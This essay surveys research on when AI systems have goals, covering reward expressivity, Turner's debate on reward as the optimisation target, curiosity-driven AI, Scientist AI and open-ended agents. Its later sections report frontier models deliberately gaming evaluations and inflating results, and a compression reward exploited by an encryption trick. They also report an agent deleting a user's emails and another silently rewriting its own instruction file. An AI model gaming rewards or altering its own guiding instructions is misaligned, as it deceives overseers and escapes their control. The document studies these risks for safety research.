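In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this test into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by its goal and a planner that works out which actions serve it. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. It may only be reacting, since it can play well without looking ahead, but a list of its reactions would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

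In their test, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description specified how the triangle would respond to each combination of what was in front of it and which way it had just moved. The agent description specified one of the balloons as the goal. Each description assigns a probability to the triangle's path, which can be converted into a code length as with the weather reports. The description that gives the shorter code is favoured, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

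| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device (92%) |

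The third row shows that an agent can pursue a goal badly and still count as an agent. The result in the fourth row depends on a model that allows the goal to change. If the goal is fixed, the agent description takes 133 bits and the triangle looks like a device. Neither description compresses random movement, since 100 random choices among four directions take 200 bits anyway. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also looked like a device, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls.

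This test rules out the trivial rewards. A reward defined to favor exactly what the lamp controller does needs one entry per state, so it is no shorter than a list of the controller's responses. The zero reward is short, but it can't be used to predict which policy the controller will follow.

Whether something counts as an agent or a device still depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals, so a triangle heading for an unmarked corner might have looked like a device. They also did not count the planner's length against the agent description. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain the same planner and a goal, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of the planner. Penalising slow programs removes this limit but can make almost everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest balancing this by penalising each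 bit of the goal more heavily.

The test can also give different results for a learning algorithm and the system it trains. The rule for TD learning fits on one line, and so does a description of its goal, "move the estimates towards the correct values", so TD learning is a borderline case, like the thermostat. A trained network with millions of weights may have a much shorter description as an agent than as a device. By this standard, a system can have a clearer goal than the process that trained it.

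### What happens when conditions change?

Attributing a goal to a system should also help us predict what it will do in new situations. In the video game CoinRun, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well until researchers moved the coin.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues use a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a thermostat so that its "heat" signal turned on the air conditioning, an ordinary thermostat would fail this test because it would keep sending the signal as the room got colder. A controller that learned from the temperature would stop. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, scores a system by how much better a supposed goal predicts its choices than a random guess does. A reward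 of zero produces a score of zero, because it gives no reason to expect one action rather than another.

Learning algorithms can pass a similar test. If the reward in the three-state loop doubles, TD learning moves all its estimates to the new correct values, even though its updates don't follow the gradient of any function. A hinge, by contrast, doesn't become stronger when someone hangs a heavier door. This suggests that Gershman's definition can reasonably be read as requiring that whatever defines success also affects how the learner changes, even if nobody writes the objective down. On this reading, the immune system counts as learning, but the hinge doesn't. The population in rock-paper-scissors doesn't count either, because it responds to its payoffs without getting better at anything.

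### Purposes that no reward can express

Rewards can express too much, since every fixed behaviour maximises some reward, but they can also express too little. According to the reward hypothesis, maximising the expected total of a single number is enough to capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this by asking whether a reward that depends only on the current state and action could express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

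Such a reward fails if the lamp's owner wants one setting by day and the other by night, and doesn't mind which is which. The first two policies in the lamp table are then equally good, and both are better than the other two. But under any reward of this kind, a policy's total is what it earns by day plus what it earns by night. The first two policies together use each setting once by day and once by night, and so do the last two, so the two pairs have the same combined total. The first two policies therefore can't both earn more than each of the last two.

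There is a simpler reason why no reward can express some rankings. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) discusses an example with two policies that differ only in a state that neither policy ever reaches. If our lamp stood where the sun never set, no reward could favour one night setting over the other. Someone might still care about the difference, perhaps because the lamp may later be moved south.

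Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. The answer depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the lamp's previous setting, a reward of 1 for every change does what the owner wants. A reward with several components also works. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such a reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies. The owner could count the steps with the lamp on and the steps with it off, and require each to make up at least half the total, a requirement that only the first two policies meet.

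Bowling and colleagues found exactly when a single reward is enough. As Hamidi and Deacon summarise the theorem, a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
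- Continuity: no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step before two prospects changes the difference between them only by the discount factor.

### Good enough instead of best

Hamidi and Deacon think living things don't meet two of these conditions. Their view builds on the work of the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1956 that organisms "satisfice", meaning they do well enough to get by instead of finding the best option.

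Minimum conditions for survival can conflict with independence. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but must keep its average risk of death in a season at or below 5% (the figures are invented):

| Strategy | Food | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed at the rich site | 100 | 8% | No |
| Feed at the poor site | 20 | 4% | Yes |
| Half the time at the rich site, half at home | 50 | 4% | Yes |
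| Half the time at the poor site, half at home | 10 | 2% | Yes |

The poor site ranks above the rich one, but the order reverses when each is mixed with the same amount of time at home. No single reward can produce this reversal, because the expected reward of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. The best plan is to visit the rich site 62.5% of the time, which brings the risk to exactly 5%. A reward of food minus 12.5 for each percentage point of risk makes this plan optimal, but it also makes visiting the rich site all the time optimal.

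This is a limit on rewards but not on objectives, because an objective function can score a whole strategy at once. For example, it can count the food a strategy yields if the risk is within the allowed level, and give the strategy zero otherwise. The animal's problem is a standard constrained optimisation problem.

Hamidi and Deacon's other objection is more fundamental. If grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked, even as equals, then completeness fails and numbers can't represent the comparison, because any two numbers are either equal or in order. They conclude that organisms don't optimise survival. But Gershman's definition requires only that a learner improve. A robot that tries random gaits until it finds one that keeps it upright, and then stops looking, has improved from failing to passing, so it has learned without maximising anything beyond that threshold. Satisficing is therefore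 only a weak argument against the claim that each learner has some standard to meet.

### Turner's argument about reward

Even if a training process has a clear objective, the system it produces may not share it. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people have misunderstood what reward does. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner does not expect very capable agents to become reward optimisers, though many people did.

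Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever it did before the reward, such as recognising a can and picking it up. In simple methods like GRPO, the reward only determines which way and how far to adjust the network, and the network need not receive the reward as an input. On this view, reward shapes the robot's habits and skills but doesn't specify what the robot should want. Once the robot is good at clearing up rubbish, it might understand that the button causes its rewards. But if by then it wants a tidy room, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons.

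An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for seeking anything that correlates with reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people don't generally make that their aim.

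Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, the agent would eventually travel to the other side of the planet to take any drug there that gave an enormous reward. Such guarantees usually require exploration so thorough that it would soon destroy a real agent.

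Writing about all of machine learning, Maier and colleagues call the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They consider finite training data an especially serious problem for this assumption because a limited sample changes the objective that training follows.

### Replies to Turner

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, and agrees that AIXI, which plans for reward explicitly, is a reward maximiser. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Any agent that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward would qualify. A simple training method might also produce a network that searches this way internally. Rentschler and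 Roberts's language model, for example, learned to use the record of its past rewards to decide which slot machine to play next.

Others point to the behavior of current language models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately take unwanted actions to score highly. The models that Owen and Bye tested also knowingly inflated their results.

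In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner answers that this is usually "specification gaming", in which a model finds an unintended way to appear to have completed a task. A reward optimiser would try to maximise the reward number itself, and would try to change the reward function if it could. Anthropic designed an experiment to lead a model towards changing its reward function, and the model almost never did. One reader, replying to the follow-up, doubts that the distinction is natural. If the task is to make a function return a low value, for instance, tampering with the function could count as either specification gaming or reward optimisation.

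A model that cheats on a test could be aiming for a high score or could have learned only that cheating works, and its behaviour alone may not show which. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen a tendency to seek them.

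*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees with Turner's main claims but proposes narrower versions of them. It adds the point summarized in its title, that the people who build these systems do pursue reward. They keep the training methods that score well and drop the others, so selection for reward continues even if no individual system seeks it.

A process without an overall objective can also produce systems that have goals, which is the reverse of Turner's case. Even if Hamidi and Deacon are right that evolution isn't mainly a maximising process, it produced animals that plan routes to food and change them when something blocks the way. Whether a training process has an objective is therefore weak evidence about what the trained system pursues.

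## Would a curious machine, or one without goals, be safer?

The more capable an AI is, the more harm it can do by pursuing the wrong goal. Some people have therefore proposed curiosity as a safe goal for a very capable AI. Others would build a system that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

### Encrypt the data, then reveal the key

In October 2009, Schmidhuber gave a talk about compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A writer for the magazine The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, found the idea thought-provoking but doubted that creativity consists mostly of stripping things down, since people admire a Jackson Pollock painting, for example, rather than any simple equations that might lie behind it.

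Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection from the audience. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk, he recalls that Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as a goal for AI and argued that it would lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key would satisfy this goal far better than science or art would.

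Suppose the device prints a million encrypted 1s. Without the key they look random, so the agent has to store a million bits. The device then prints the 256-bit key, which lets a short program reproduce the whole stream. The agent earns a reward of nearly a million bits, compared with 90 for discovering that a light is always off. The device can repeat this with a new key.

Yudkowsky uses the episode to illustrate that people who propose a goal tend to think of ways to achieve it that they already like, while a capable agent searches more options. A weaker agent might do real science because it couldn't build the device, so tests on it would be falsely reassuring.

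Yudkowsky also argues that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, just as travellers to Toronto and Tokyo both start by going to the airport. Even an agent playing with encrypted data would have those reasons if every extra device increased its reward. This assumes that the agent plans to get reward, and Turner argues that training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

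### When does the trick work?

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Looks, examines a version of the problem that Steve Rayhawk suggested. A pseudo-random number generator turns a secret seed of *n* bits into a sequence of 2*n* bits. The agent stores the sequence, then learns the seed. It can replace the 2*n* bits with the seed and the generator's program, which has a fixed length, so it saves about *n* bits. The saving has no upper limit, because *n* can be any number.

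Whether the agent gets a reward depends on how its compressor counts computing time. Suppose a generator turns a 100-bit seed into a 200-bit sequence, and the length of its program can be ignored.

If we ignore computing time, the agent can store about the first 100 bits of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits. That seed then generates the rest of the sequence. The agent already needs only about 100 bits, so learning the seed wouldn't reduce what it has to store.

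Looks also considers a compressor that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, as the Speed Prior does. Looks estimates that learning the seed then saves at most about log *n* bits, or 7 here, which seems too low. Trying all the seeds adds about 107 bits under this rule, and storing the beginning of the sequence adds another 100. The total of 207 is no better than storing all 200 bits, so learning the seed would still save about 90.

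In practice, an agent can't try all the seeds. Trying 2¹⁰⁰ of them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Schmidhuber's theory is meant for agents with limited computing power, and Looks concludes that these are the agents the trick works for.

Looks therefore proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Progress on the knowledge in books or on pictures of human faces would get weight, while progress on pseudo-random sequences would get none. Looks concedes that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical.

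The weights would stop the simplest version of the trick, but an agent could still use it on data with a high weight. For example, it could generate a million portraits whose fine detail comes from a secret seed, store them, and then look up the seed. A rule that gives weight to pictures of faces would reward the resulting compression. The weights also have to come from someone who knows what is important, and a curious agent is most useful where nobody knows that yet. A new kind of star might first appear as interference in a radio signal, and a sensible person could have given that interference a weight of zero.

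Mittal and Gupta's fixed, hidden test would also block the trick, because it wouldn't include the agent's own sequences, but someone would have to choose the test.

### Would a curious AI look after people?

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He wanted to make its models "maximally curious" and expected an AI that tries to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). His reason, quoted in an earlier Fortune article (2023), was that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

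The blogger Scott Alexander sympathised with the aim but rejected the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the ones they study. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the other half. It might also decide that simulating people takes fewer resources than keeping them alive.

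Even an AI that found happy people interesting could lose interest after studying them for long enough. Schmidhuber's formula has this property by design, since an agent gets no further reward from a pattern it has already learned. Alexander adds that under some formal definitions of curiosity, random noise would be more interesting than people.

Musk may well be right that people are more interesting than rocks. But his plan works only if letting people live as they wish remains more interesting than anything else the AI could do with them or with the resources they use, and his argument gives no reason to think it would.

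Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably make an AI curious in the intended sense. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curiously, and it explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons. It may actually have learned to seek certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which a powerful enough AI could achieve by emptying the solar system. Any goal people try to train into an AI has this problem, but Alexander thinks curiosity makes it harder to correct. People can tell an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, while an AI that is only curious has no reason to obey.

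*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, observes that people usually value truth because it helps them make useful predictions and achieve their other goals. An AI with almost any goal would have the same reason to learn about the world, so its curiosity would be little evidence of how it would treat people.

Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that around the release of xAI's Grok 4 model, Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity but wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. Grok is a chatbot based on a language model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about Musk's original claim, which concerned a superintelligence driven by curiosity.

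### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Curiosity may also lead an agent into an accident. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed the curious agent Inq, dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Their theorem covers agents that, like Inq, are sure to end up doing as well as possible from their current position in every computable world. Such an agent will eventually either cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose any real chance of causing it.

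Suppose the agent's world contains a red button:

1. The agent presses the button 50 times, gets nothing good, and never presses it again.
2. Some computable world is exactly like the real one so far, but gives the highest possible reward forever after the 51st press.
3. In that world the agent would never find the reward, so it isn't an agent that eventually does as well as possible in every world.
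4. The same argument applies after 51 presses, 52 presses and so on. An agent that meets the standard must therefore keep pressing the button from time to time, for as long as it can.

If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the cumulative risk reaches 63% after 100 presses and more than 99% after 500. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses access to the button and to every other means of destroying itself. The paper calls such an agent "incapacitated", because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself.

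The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the accident will happen. But it covers harm to others as well as to the agent, because it applies to a chemical leak as it does to any other event.

Curiosity isn't the only cause, since Thompson sampling has no reward for information but still explores enough for a slightly weaker version of the theorem to apply. AIXI, however, may stop exploring when the risk outweighs the expected benefit. Earlier work treated this as a failure to find the best policy, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter think it seems reasonable. For example, one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly, but never tested the idea.

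### Asking someone who knows

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor act instead. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

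They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than Inq, two other thorough explorers and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps.

The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe. Mentee may enter a trap while seeking reward because it has generalised badly from what it has seen. Like Inq's guarantee, the proof covers only what is still possible from the agent's current position, so it can hold even for an agent already in a trap.

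In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a stricter measure, the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. An agent that is 99.9% safe each day has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days. They prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows rules that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

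*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also have to collect rewards. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation also applies to similar ones. A curious agent can therefore avoid traps if someone already knows where they are, but this helps little with experiments nobody has tried.

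### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could assist human researchers and act as a guardrail for other AI systems by judging whether their actions are dangerous.

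Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how to train such a system and why it might be safe. They think a language model that learns to continue human writing can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Training on human feedback then rewards it for the effects its answers have on people. Their design tries to avoid both problems:

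1. A program sorts the training data into facts and claims. It records a measurement as a fact, but turns "Red is the best color" into a record that a certain person said so. A plea not to be switched off would likewise become something that someone wrote, and the system would have to explain it without having any reason to imitate it.
2. A predictor learns to give each statement the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give it on the same data.
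3. The effects of its predictions never influence its training. It learns from a fixed set of data, and anything people observe after they start using it can enter only the data for a later training run.
4. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

The third rule matters because publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose the system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 95% chance of failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank probably fails, but if it publishes 5%, the bank probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a predictor rewarded when its forecasts proved accurate could learn to publish whichever one made events easiest to predict. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor gets no reward for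 either outcome, and a separate program chooses between the forecasts by rules that people can inspect.

A predictor might still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. To use invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would require the predictor to give many false reassurances that fit together. The argument for a modest C is that nothing in training rewards harmful effects. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. If the same internal planning that makes a predictor accurate also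 made it more likely to be dangerous, C could be large.

One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the third rule. In it, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, partly depending on the published forecast. The rule's mathematical form is a symmetry that requires a predictor to pull just as hard towards −5 as towards 5, so it can't steer the number to 5 from both sides. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

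Progress since 2025 has been mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors that interact. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, which would also need independent verification and controls on what the AI can do.

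### Can a predictor choose experiments without having a goal?

A scientist has to decide what to test as well as predict the results. Suppose a laboratory connects the predictor to a short program that lists 50 possible experiments, estimates how much each would change the predictor's beliefs, and runs the one with the highest estimate. The combined system would be very close to Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's knowledge-seeking agent, which combines Bayesian prediction with a search for information. If the program chose experiments for profit instead, the system would resemble AIXI.

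When someone uses the predictor this way, the combined system has a goal even if the predictor doesn't acquire one. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any goal-seeking to happen in a separate program that people can read, with the predictor as its guardrail. They also state that their guarantees don't prevent people from building the predictor into an agent, and that their argument doesn't cover the safety of such agents.

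People can inspect, change or delete a goal in a readable program more easily than one hidden among billions of parameters, but it can still be a bad goal. A program that sought compression progress could come across Yudkowsky's encryption device, and an honest predictor would correctly forecast a large reward for building it. The guardrail would block the device only if it predicted that the device would cause a harm on its list.

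The guardrail is also likely to be least reliable when it assesses experiments. The most informative experiments are often those whose results are hardest for the predictor to forecast, and their dangers may be just as hard to forecast. A strict guardrail will reject many informative experiments, while a lenient one may let the agent fall into the kind of trap that Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins but leave open whether the available data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards.

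People could also bring goals back by choosing between predictors. If a laboratory trained ten and kept the one whose suggested experiments led to the most successful products, it would be selecting for effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues' rules forbid this kind of selection within a training run, and developers would have to follow a similar rule across runs.

### Open-ended search

Evolution and novelty search have no final goal, but they produce agents instead of predictions. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why open-ended searches like these may be harder to control than ordinary machine learning, where the designer tries to write the purpose directly into the training objective. The incentives in an open-ended search, such as rewards for surviving and reproducing, are only a guess about what conditions might lead to something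 good. The agents may then have goals that match neither the incentives nor the designer's purpose.

AI safety researchers usually treat the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want as a warning. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman also see a benefit in it, because people came to value things like justice and creativity, which do not simply serve reproduction. They suggest it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that produced them. But an agent could just as easily outgrow those incentives in a harmful direction, and the paper offers few confident recommendations for preventing this.

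Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what evolution has made. But when people brought cane toads to Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged other wildlife and had no effect on the pest.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman also ask whether a search can find good designs without testing a disastrous one. They propose a simple benchmark in which novelty search must discover as many behaviours as possible without testing any that crash a robot into a wall. Crashes are harmless in simulation, but a robot that is safe there may still fail in the real world. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) similarly treats open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, and expresses the hope that safe exploration methods will help.

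Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that no single safety check can be enough for an open-ended system. They define such a system as one whose outputs become harder to predict the longer ago someone stopped studying it. A check done today may therefore reveal little about what the system will produce next year. This doesn't make the system dangerous, since a program that kept inventing new melodies would also fit the definition. The definition also requires that people who keep watching the system get better at predicting it, which is a reason to repeat the checks.

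Sheth and colleagues describe early signs of trouble in agents built with the OpenClaw software. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it ran short of working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that guided its behaviour, and people noticed the change only two weeks later. The first agent was still pursuing an ordinary task, so even a system with goals can drift in this way if it can lose or change the instructions that keep it safe.

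Experiments on agents that improve themselves have found similar problems. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Agents that relied on memories of past successes also learned to game their rewards. One remedy reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour in those tests only from 71.8% to 51.4%. *SEABench* (2026) argues that earlier research compared agents before and after they changed themselves without showing that the changes caused particular failures. Its benchmark tries to trace each failure to a specific change the agent made to its own memory, skills or tools.
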